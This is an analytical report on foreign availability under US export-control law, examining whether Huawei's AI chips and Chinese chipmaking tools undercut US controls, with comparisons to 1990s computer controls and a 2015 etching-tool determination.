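# Foreign availability and the effectiveness of US export controls on AI chips

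## What does foreign availability mean in US export law?

Foreign availability is the principle in US export-control law that a control on an item is ineffective when the target country can get a comparable item in sufficient quantity from outside the United States. Congress wrote a test for foreign availability into the Export Administration Act of 1979 (EAA). Exporters have cited the principle in disputes over computers, encryption and machine tools, and since 2022 over the chips that train and run artificial intelligence.

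An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, handles licensing for most civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List describes each item by its technical characteristics and shows which destinations require a license. Officials judge applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of denial, meaning they normally refuse, or case-by-case review, meaning they weigh each application on its facts.

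The present controls on China's AI industry date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required licenses for advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. BIS later extended the controls to Macau because it feared that goods would pass from there to mainland China, and in October 2023 it issued a further rule on the equipment (BIS, 2023). In January 2025 it added a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce this rule, but in June 2026 the requirement was still in the *Regional stability* section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls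 by moving Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.

### The four criteria

The formal test is in Part 768 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The Secretary of Commerce may find foreign availability only when the evidence meets all four of the test's criteria.

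| Criterion | Definition | Examples of useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country produces the item itself or can obtain it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, an eyewitness report of the item in use |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside the jurisdiction of the United States | The maker's name and address, a list of components and their origins |
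| Sufficient quantity | The amount that would make the US control, or the denial of a license, ineffective in achieving its purpose | Serial production, foreign inventories, spare factory capacity |
| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics in the Control List entry and is alike in function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control | Samples, manuals, independent comparisons, proof that users can swap one item for the other |

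For a "controlled country", a category that includes China, the quantity required is the amount that meets the country's *military* needs, so that US exports would add nothing significant to its military potential. The definition does not include commercial demand. On a literal reading, a small domestic output would meet the criterion if it could supply the country's armed forces, even if private companies were left badly short. Whether commercial demand counts could decide the result for AI chips, because commercial companies buy most of them. BIS could argue that a commercial data center in China may also serve the military, which would raise the quantity needed. Part 768 does not settle how to count such shared capacity.

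The quality criterion also leaves BIS room for judgment. A foreign item must match the performance threshold in the Control List, but that is not enough, because officials may compare any attribute that bears on the reason for the control. For an AI chip, those attributes could plausibly include memory speed or how well thousands of chips work together.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* states that an item from a member of a multilateral export-control regime is ordinarily not available in fact if that country exports it only under license. A claim of foreign availability can therefore fail even when a factory in an allied country makes an excellent substitute, if the two governments cooperate on export controls.

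### How an assessment runs

BIS uses a foreign availability assessment to decide whether the four criteria are met. Any party may ask for one by filing a submission with supporting evidence. A technical advisory committee, which advises the government on one field of controlled goods, may certify that there is foreign availability to a controlled country. The Secretary may also begin an assessment without a request. If BIS denies an exporter a license on national security grounds, the exporter has 90 days to file a submission, and the evidence must concern that export. A request to remove the control entirely can be filed at any time.

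The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks claimants for model names, the makers' locations, production and sales figures, and the extent to which the foreign item depends on US technology or parts. Catalogs, trade journals and photographs are acceptable evidence, though one document will rarely prove a criterion. The time limit for the assessment starts only after BIS decides that the file gives it enough reason to believe foreign availability may exist. BIS then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for information. They contribute, among other things, an analysis of the target country's military needs, which an exporter could hardly produce alone.

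The Secretary must decide on a claim within four months of starting an assessment, and must notify the claimant in writing and submit the result for publication by the end of the fifth month. If a committee certifies foreign availability, the Secretary must decide within 90 days. Assessments that the Secretary initiates have no deadline.

If the finding is negative, the control stays and the claimant may appeal. If it is positive, the Secretary removes the national security control or approves the license in question. The Secretary removed the control on etching equipment for chip factories, for example, after a 2015 finding on Chinese-made equipment. Removing a control also lifts it from less capable items of the same kind. A license approved on this ground covers only the items, countries and quantities in the application, and the Secretary may not approve one so large that it would itself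 defeat the control. The exporter can still be refused a license for foreign policy reasons.

The President can also issue a National Security Override, which keeps the control in place despite the finding, on the ground that its absence "would prove detrimental to the United States national security". The government must then negotiate with the countries that supply the item to end the foreign availability. An override lasts six months, and the President may extend it by up to twelve more after certifying to Congress that the talks are progressing. If the talks fail, BIS must remove the license requirement.

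The United States can therefore lawfully respond to a positive finding only by lifting the control or ending the foreign supply. If China can buy a comparable machine from Japan, the control may still be worth keeping while the United States negotiates with Japan. This override is poorly suited to items that China makes itself. Those items are available in fact, and the United States would have to negotiate with the Chinese government to end the supply. Such talks seem unlikely to succeed, and if they failed, the United States would have to lift the control.

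### From the EAA to ECRA

Congress let the EAA, the statute behind this procedure, expire in 1994, revived it in 2000 and let it expire again in August 2001 (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003, *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization*). Each time, the President kept the export regulations in force under emergency economic powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gave BIS a permanent legal basis. It also repealed most of the EAA, including section 5, which contained the foreign availability test.

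Part 768 survived because Section 1768 of ECRA, a saving clause, kept existing export regulations in force until the government modifies or revokes them. BIS has done little to modernize Part 768. In May 2026 it still cited the EAA as its authority, provided for consultation with CoCom, the Cold War committee of allied governments that dissolved in 1994, and listed Estonia and Romania as controlled countries alongside China and Russia.

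ECRA has its own, looser provisions on foreign supply. In section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress declared that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective in preventing end-users from acquiring those items". Congress added in the same paragraph that unilateral controls should be limited to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. It judged such controls less effective rather than ineffective, and it left room for the United States to act alone.

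Section 4813 of the U.S. Code, *Additional authorities*, requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish a process to assess whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in quantities sufficient to make the control ineffective, "including a mechanism to address that disparity". The section keeps the EAA's quality and quantity tests but drops its deadlines and its rule that BIS must lift the control unless the President overrides the finding. Congress did not define the "mechanism". Decontrol would qualify and, on a natural reading, so would negotiation with the supplier's government. BIS might even argue that a foreign direct product rule qualifies, which would extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

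### Why the formal procedure appears to miss AI chips

Every entry on the Commerce Control List carries one or more reasons for control, which determine the procedures that apply. Fergusson and colleagues explain that national security controls restrict goods that would contribute significantly to a threatening country's military capability. Foreign policy controls serve broader aims, including human rights, anti-terrorism and regional stability.

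The entry for AI chips is 3A090. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists regional stability and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control, but not national security. The upper tier of the entry covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, along with less powerful chips that have high computing power for their size. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. In June 2026 the eCFR still placed the license requirement for these chips among the regional stability controls, which BIS maintains "in support of U.S. foreign policy".

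Part 768, however, applies only to the extent that BIS controls an item for national security purposes, and since 1996 it has also excluded certain encryption items. Together, the two texts imply that an exporter of AI chips cannot demand a foreign availability assessment, though this is an inference about 3A090, not a ruling by BIS or a court. The eCFR's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748*, which contains the license application instructions, explicitly confines Part 768 claims to items controlled for national security reasons. Applicants with other goods may attach evidence of foreign supply if they label it "outside the scope of part 768".

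Such evidence may carry little weight. BIS added the instruction in *Technical Corrections to the Export Administration Regulations* (2008), with the stated purpose of making the government more aware of foreign supply. The accompanying paperwork statement, *Justification*, says the information "would have no impact on the review of the license application". This shows that BIS saw no duty to act on what it received, but the statement predates both ECRA and the AI chip controls, so it is poor evidence of how officials treat a chipmaker's application today.

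An exporter could contest this reading. Part 768 refers to national security *purposes*, and BIS defends its chip controls in those terms. In the January 2026 rule, it described the conditions on H200 sales as "intended to protect U.S. national security interests". This argument has some commonsense force, but the formal label in the Control List and the wording of the application form count against it. Section 4813 gives the exporter a better argument, because the duty there covers any item controlled under ECRA, whatever the reason for control, while Part 768 is narrower.

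The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may still consider foreign supply when it chooses. Its end-use controls cover supercomputers, advanced chip production and chipmaking equipment. The text of these controls, which BIS reprinted in part in January 2026, provides for case-by-case review where a foreign-made item not subject to their license requirements "performs the same function". That clause has no quantity criterion or deadline, and an applicant can obtain at most a license.

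BIS used the same discretion in the H200 decision. It relaxed its policy for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a set memory bandwidth without going through the formal procedure in Part 768. It cited US leadership in AI and attached conditions that mostly protect American customers, such as a cap on shipments to China at half the volume shipped for use in the United States. For AI chips, then, foreign availability is a policy argument that officials may accept or ignore.

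### The precedent of high-performance computers

The United States had a similar dispute over computing power in the 1990s, when it controlled computer exports by performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996 the executive branch raised the thresholds and sorted countries into four tiers. Civilian buyers in China and Russia, both in the third tier, could then get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, while military buyers there needed a license starting at 2,000 MTOPS. The number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

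A key basis for the change was a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and uncontrollable, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would follow by 1997. *Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), found no empirical evidence or analysis behind that conclusion. The Stanford study also concerned *US-made* machines that would reach other countries through resale, which may well weaken a control but does not establish that a non-US source exists.

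GAO reached a different answer when it applied the EAA's own description of foreign availability. Subsidiaries of US companies, which had to obey US controls, dominated the overseas market. Of three Japanese competitors, two reported no sales to third-tier countries and the third gave no usable data. A German company had made some such sales, but Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had controls similar to those of the US. The computers that Russia, China and India had developed themselves were believed to have limited capability. GAO concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to these countries from foreign sources without restrictions.

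By then, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998 required a President who wanted to raise the threshold to report on the supply of such computers from foreign countries, their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. This requirement was separate from Part 768. In November 1999, GAO judged that the President's July 1999 report had covered foreign supply and military uses but had not assessed the effect on national security.

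GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) was harsher than the previous review. In January 2002 the President had raised the threshold for countries such as China from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. This was the seventh revision since 1993, and together the revisions had raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. The justification was that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys, an American company, was making such a server. None of the five foreign companies on the list was producing the machine that was supposed to make the US control pointless, and the processor inside it was also American.

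Commerce had not conducted a foreign availability assessment. Its officials told GAO that none was needed because industry "had made its case informally". The department later cited its own market analysis but did not supply it when GAO asked. GAO also objected that the President's report did not mention that unrestricted exports would give countries of concern computers they had struggled to build themselves.

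The State Department conceded several of these shortcomings but still defended the decision. It argued that no threshold for single machines could be effective because countries could link smaller computers into clusters. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not offer capabilities comparable to a stand-alone high-performance computer.

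## Are Chinese AI chips good enough and plentiful enough to make US controls ineffective?

Chinese AI chips can do some of the work of restricted American chips, but China makes too few of them to supply its own AI industry. Most of the evidence concerns Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, whose Ascend processors compete with Nvidia's. Huawei also connects hundreds or thousands of weaker chips into single systems, which has revived the old dispute over whether a cluster can replace a better computer.

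### How good Huawei's chips are

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, and memory bandwidth measures how fast it moves data to and from its memory. Training, in which developers produce a model's weights from large amounts of data, needs plenty of both. Inference, or running a finished model, often depends more on bandwidth. The table uses peak rates from the research group Epoch AI and from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, along with Nvidia's specifications for its older chips.

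| Chip | Maker | TPP (approximate) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,700 | 3.2 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 3.4 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 54,000 | 8.0 |

All three Ascend chips exceed a TPP of 4,800, the threshold for the upper tier of entry 3A090, so China already makes chips that an American company could not sell there without a license. The 910C calculates about five times as fast as the H20, a version of the H200 that Nvidia cut down for China, and about four-fifths as fast as the H200. The case for foreign availability is strongest for the H20, weaker for the H200 and very weak for the B300.

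The newer 950 chips have a lower TPP than the 910C. Huawei gave them smaller processors, probably because Chinese factories struggle to make large ones without defects. The 950PR also has slow memory, since Huawei cannot get enough of the fast kind. Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, which processes the user's prompt and depends more on computing power than on memory bandwidth. The 950DT has faster memory for the second stage, which generates the answer. If the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers over three times as much computing power per dollar.

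Huawei's chips do worse in use than on paper. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, found the 910C to perform about 60% as well as an H100, although it has about 80% of the TPP. (In an appendix he gives the comparison chip as the H200, which has the same TPP but more bandwidth.)

Software probably explains part of the shortfall. Developers have spent years tuning their programs to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. By June 2026, Huawei chips had helped refine a DeepSeek model, but *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

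Analysts disagree about how long this weakness will last. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

The evidence now suggests that Huawei's chips are good enough for inference. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the system was already handling large-scale traffic from real users. *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the median wait for the first token of an answer on the 950DT was 277 milliseconds, with prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, or short pieces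 of text. The chip is evidently good enough for a commercial service, but these results do not show whether it can train a frontier model.

Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that they would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Feith (2026), in his Senate Banking Committee testimony *AI and the American Dream*, put the present gap at five to eight times and also projected seventeen, but he cited McGuire for these numbers, so his testimony is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI's own estimate for 2027 is 17.5 times. All of these projections depend on company roadmaps, and Somala and Bye (2026) noted in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September 2026.

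### Linking more chips together

Huawei has responded to the gap by building larger systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's TPP gives about 4.9 million for the CloudMatrix (384 × 12,700) and 3.9 million for a rack of B300s (72 × 54,000). Huawei can therefore match or beat an Nvidia rack's theoretical performance, but needs more than five times as many chips.

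The chips must also exchange data constantly, and a chip waiting for data does no work. In the CloudMatrix, every chip can communicate with every other at the system's full speed, but that is less than half the speed of Nvidia's rack. Huawei cannot maintain this uniform speed in its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects 8,192 chips. Neighboring chips have fast links, but data for distant chips must cross shared and possibly congested parts of the network. Good software can keep most traffic local, and some models suit the design well, especially those that divide their work among many small "expert" components. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei could narrow the gap this way, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that Huawei has closed it.

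Larger systems also use more electricity, because Huawei must power more chips as well as the switches and optical links between them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) examines a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on 910B and 910C chips. The data center has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, and its computing equipment uses 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, before networking. China has abundant energy, so it may be able to supply the extra power more easily than it can get enough chips.

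### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's main estimate for Huawei was 400,000, and his deliberately aggressive one was 800,000. Epoch AI now puts the 2025 figure at 800,000, in line with McGuire's aggressive estimate, and expects 1.5 million in 2026.

Counting chips is misleading because their power differs so much. Analysts convert them to H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of each chip by its performance relative to an H100. Epoch AI's production estimate for 2026 consists of about 1.07 million chips of the 950 series and 430,000 910Cs. A 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, and a 910C about 0.8 times as much:

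- 950 series: 1,070,000 × 0.5 = 535,000
- 910C: 430,000 × 0.8 = 344,000
- Total: about 880,000 H100-equivalents

If the 910C performs at only 60% of an H100, the total falls to about 790,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s because most are far more powerful than an H100. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of total US production.

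Chinese demand is harder to measure, but it clearly exceeds this supply. ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites an estimate that China will have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign clouds in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The capacity rented in 2026 alone is larger than Huawei's output for the year. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese buyers took a fifth of Nvidia's computing power today, they would receive 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about five times what Huawei can make. This is only a rough guide, because China's share of Nvidia's revenue may differ from its share of the computing power Nvidia sells. Huawei also shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as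 China's own demand outstrips supply*. Other Chinese firms make AI chips, but McGuire estimates that Cambricon, one of the most prominent, would add only about an eighth to Huawei's total.

One limit on production is yield, the share of chips that work. Defects are spread roughly evenly across a silicon wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips usable would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimeter chips usable. Huawei therefore builds each 950 from smaller pieces, although each piece has less computing power.

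The tighter limit at present is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips in its estimate, only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, which use slower memory that China can make itself. The remaining 510,000 account for over two-fifths of the year's computing power. They depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, so some of this year's supply will be hard to repeat.

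Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei might make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In a much more optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2030 output at 12 to 18 million. That would be a large supply by today's standards, but demand will also have grown.

The shortage is visible in individual data centers. Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

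### What counts as enough

Whether this supply is sufficient depends on what the control is for. Part 768 measures supply against China's military needs, which Huawei may already be able to meet. Horinger has about as much computing power as the world's largest AI data center had in August 2024, which Epoch AI estimates at 80,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's 2026 output would fill nearly eleven sites of that size. Unless the Chinese military needs far more than this, a strict reading of the quantity criterion could favor the exporter. An exporter of Nvidia's best chips would still have trouble meeting the quality criterion.

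McGuire describes a broader purpose for the controls, to hinder China's ability to develop and run AI models at scale. On that view, a chip shortage across the Chinese economy is evidence that the controls work, even if the military has all it needs. Commercial developers in China lack computing power, and several have said so publicly.

A third purpose is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Huawei could undermine this aim with far fewer chips, because each lab that adapts its models to Huawei's CANN software has less reason to return to Nvidia. Supporters of chip sales can therefore accept that Huawei's output is small and still want to relax the control. But their argument concerns market share and does not show that China can replace the chips it is denied.

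### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On December 8, 2025, it announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

The reported reasoning behind the December decision is close to a foreign availability argument. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials had studied the CloudMatrix 384 and concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. They considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the market to overwhelm Huawei. They decided to allow H200 exports with a 25% fee but withhold Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

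If the report is right, the officials greatly overestimated the supply. Epoch AI expects 430,000 910Cs in 2026, and even its total for all Ascend chips is only 1.5 million. Officials also appear to have given much weight to whole-system performance, where Huawei is strongest. A CloudMatrix may rival an Nvidia rack, but it uses 384 scarce chips.

The rule that put the decision into effect in January 2026 has a different rationale. In the preamble (Federal Register, 2026), BIS justifies the rule by citing US leadership in AI and safeguards, and does not mention Huawei or the supply of Chinese chips. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from them. It must also screen users, keep the chips from military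 buyers and have an independent US laboratory test each shipment.

Shipments to China are capped at 50% of the US volume, measured in total TPP, so the cap rises with American sales and would not change if Huawei doubled its output or stopped production. A rule based on foreign availability would presumably tie the cap to Chinese supply. The policy also differs from Part 768 in banning military use, since the H200 licenses serve the commercial demand that Part 768's formal quantity test excludes.

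Few H200s reached China at first. Feith testified in June 2026 that China had received none as of April. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had US licenses but deliveries were still negligible. This was partly because Beijing, which had earlier refused imports of the H20, blocked the H200 until August, when it began to approve imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent then took the first deliveries. Each had a US license for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reported that those chips were to go to Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

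Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped shipping them. Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the sales would amount to about 80,000 H200s, with less than a tenth of the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. McGuire had warned about the effects of selling China 3 million H200s in the year.

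A government can refuse imports to protect a domestic supplier even while its companies are short of chips, so Beijing's resistance doesn't necessarily mean that China no longer needs American chips. Feith suggests that some officials want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei chips, and that others may be holding out for Blackwells. McGuire thought the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. The decision to admit some H200s in August fits these explanations better than the idea that Huawei had met the demand.

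### Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips

China also gets American computing power without buying it under license. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China.

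Chips that Chinese buyers obtain by evasion or through a gap in the rules are leakage, not foreign availability, as were the US-made computers resold in the 1990s. This leakage may weaken the control more than Huawei does, but the United States can try to cut off the supply by enforcing its rules. Lifting the control would let Chinese buyers obtain the same chips openly. An exporter could reply that an unenforceable control is as useless as one that foreign manufacturers have undercut. That may be a good reason to change the policy, but it requires evidence that enforcement cannot work, which evidence about Huawei's factories would not provide.

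Rental was a gap in the rules until BIS acted on November 16, 2026. Overseas data centers that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, and exporters need additional licenses to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). BIS considers these five countries more likely than most to let chips reach unauthorized destinations. Data centers and exporters must also check whether a customer has Chinese owners, and companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get the new licenses (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

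The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of also diverting some chips to China. Both activities depend on American hardware, which gives BIS a way to intervene. A Malaysian data center full of Huawei's Ascend chips would be harder for BIS to control, and it would be a true case of foreign supply. For now, Huawei has too few chips to offer that on a large scale.

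## Can China get chipmaking tools without the United States?

China can get many chipmaking tools without American companies. Its own manufacturers compete in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add material on a silicon wafer. Japanese and Dutch companies sell it other tools as far as their governments allow. China depends most on foreign suppliers for advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, and for tools that inspect wafers for defects.

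Chipmaking tools affect how many AI chips Huawei's suppliers can make. Exporters won a foreign availability claim for etching tools in 2015, and that case shows how the legal test works in practice.

### The etching case of 2014 and 2015

The case concerned "anisotropic plasma dry etching" equipment, which uses an electrically charged gas to cut mainly straight down into a wafer, so a factory can place narrow features close together. Factories use these tools to make flash memory, microprocessors and other chips, some of which go into radars and satellite communications. BIS controlled the tools for national security reasons under entry 3B001.c of the Commerce Control List and required a license to export them to China.

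In a submission filed on July 16, 2014, SEMI, a trade association of companies that supply chip factories, claimed that Chinese companies already made comparable etching tools in sufficient quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that the evidence justified an assessment, which it opened on September 8. According to the bureau's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the assessment covered tools for features of 65 nanometers (billionths of a meter) or less. Their etching also had to vary by no more than 10% across the wafer, measured at three standard deviations and excluding the outer 2 millimeters.

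BIS gave the public 15 days to comment. It asked for the names and models of Chinese tools, the makers' locations, figures for production, sales and exports, and any American test results. It also asked what the control cost US companies, although economic harm is not one of the four criteria in Part 768.

Officials then consulted other agencies and exporters and traveled to China, where they visited a company whose etching tools met the specifications in the entry. They also visited a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) that was using a Chinese tool. In February 2015, about five months after the assessment opened, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security found that the tools met all four criteria. His determination appeared in the Federal Register (2015).

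The visit to the toolmaker gave BIS direct evidence of a non-US source, and the visit to the foundry showed that a Chinese factory had such a tool and could use it. The finding on quantity is harder to assess because BIS published neither a production figure nor an estimate of what the Chinese military needed. The case is therefore little help in judging how many AI chips would be enough.

In its finding on quality, BIS reported that the Chinese tools met the entry's specifications, but it did not publish a comparison with the best American tools. The entry set an upper limit of 65 nanometers on feature size but no lower limit, so it also covered American tools that could etch much finer features. If an entry is this broad, a Chinese product that barely qualifies may undermine the control on much better American products.

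### How BIS relaxed the control and later restored it

BIS did not delete the entry that spring because the control implemented a US commitment under the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members (41 countries at the time) agree on common control lists by consensus. It instead sent the State Department a proposal to remove the tools from the shared list.

In the meantime, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) made the tools eligible for License Exception CIV in May, along with the software and technology for making them. Exporters could ship them to civilian users in China without a license but still needed one for military users. This was an odd remedy for a finding under Part 768, which measures supply against military needs. If the Chinese military could already get enough of these tools at home, the remaining restriction achieved little.

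BIS abolished the CIV exception in 2020. In October 2022 it began requiring a license to send any tool under its jurisdiction, including etching tools, to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. The October 2023 equipment rule put certain advanced etching tools under 3B001.c. It defined them by particular technical features instead of the old 65-nanometer limit, so the 2015 finding does not show that China can make them.

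The 2023 rule controls these tools for reasons that include national security and regional stability. An exporter of etching tools could therefore probably file a claim under Part 768, which an exporter of AI chips apparently cannot do. A successful claim would remove only the national security control, so BIS could still refuse licenses on regional stability grounds.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected to the October 2023 rules, warning that broad unilateral controls encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere. Those customers can buy chipmaking tools from companies in allied countries and China, and the US government has tried to cut off the allied supply instead of lifting its own controls.

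### Supply from Japan and the Netherlands

Japan's Tokyo Electron makes etching and deposition tools that compete with American ones. The Dutch company ASML dominates advanced lithography, where Nikon and Canon of Japan also make machines. If the United States blocks the sale of an American etching tool to a Chinese factory and Japan allows Tokyo Electron to sell a comparable one, the American company loses the sale and the factory may be little affected.

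The United States can try to close this gap through agreements with its allies. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls on chipmaking tools in 2023. An agreement can also defeat a claim of foreign availability, since a tool that an ally exports only under license ordinarily does not count as available in fact. But each government decides for itself which tools to cover, how strictly to license them and whether its companies may service machines already in China.

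The alternative is to extend US controls to the allies' own exports through the foreign direct product rule. A Dutch lithography machine may contain American components and chips designed with American software. If BIS claims jurisdiction on that basis, ASML needs a US license even for a machine it assembles in the Netherlands and ships directly to China.

BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools in December 2024 but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other partner countries. The exemption avoids a conflict with allies and leaves the decision on those exports to their governments. As a result, the United States does not use its strongest legal power against Japan and the Netherlands, the two countries whose companies are best able to replace American toolmakers.

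### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress would set a deadline for allies to match the US controls. Representative Baumgartner of Washington introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act, H.R. 8170) in the House on April 2, 2026. The bill would require US officials to identify "chokepoint" tools that China and other countries of concern cannot adequately make, and then to ask allied suppliers to control them. If the allies did not comply in time, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction over their exports.

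The bill would also restrict sales to particular Chinese factories. The sponsors' announcement, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, lists all facilities run by Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The bill also covers Chinese toolmakers, which would lose access to American and allied components. It would thus try to block the tools that China cannot yet make and prevent foreign availability from developing.

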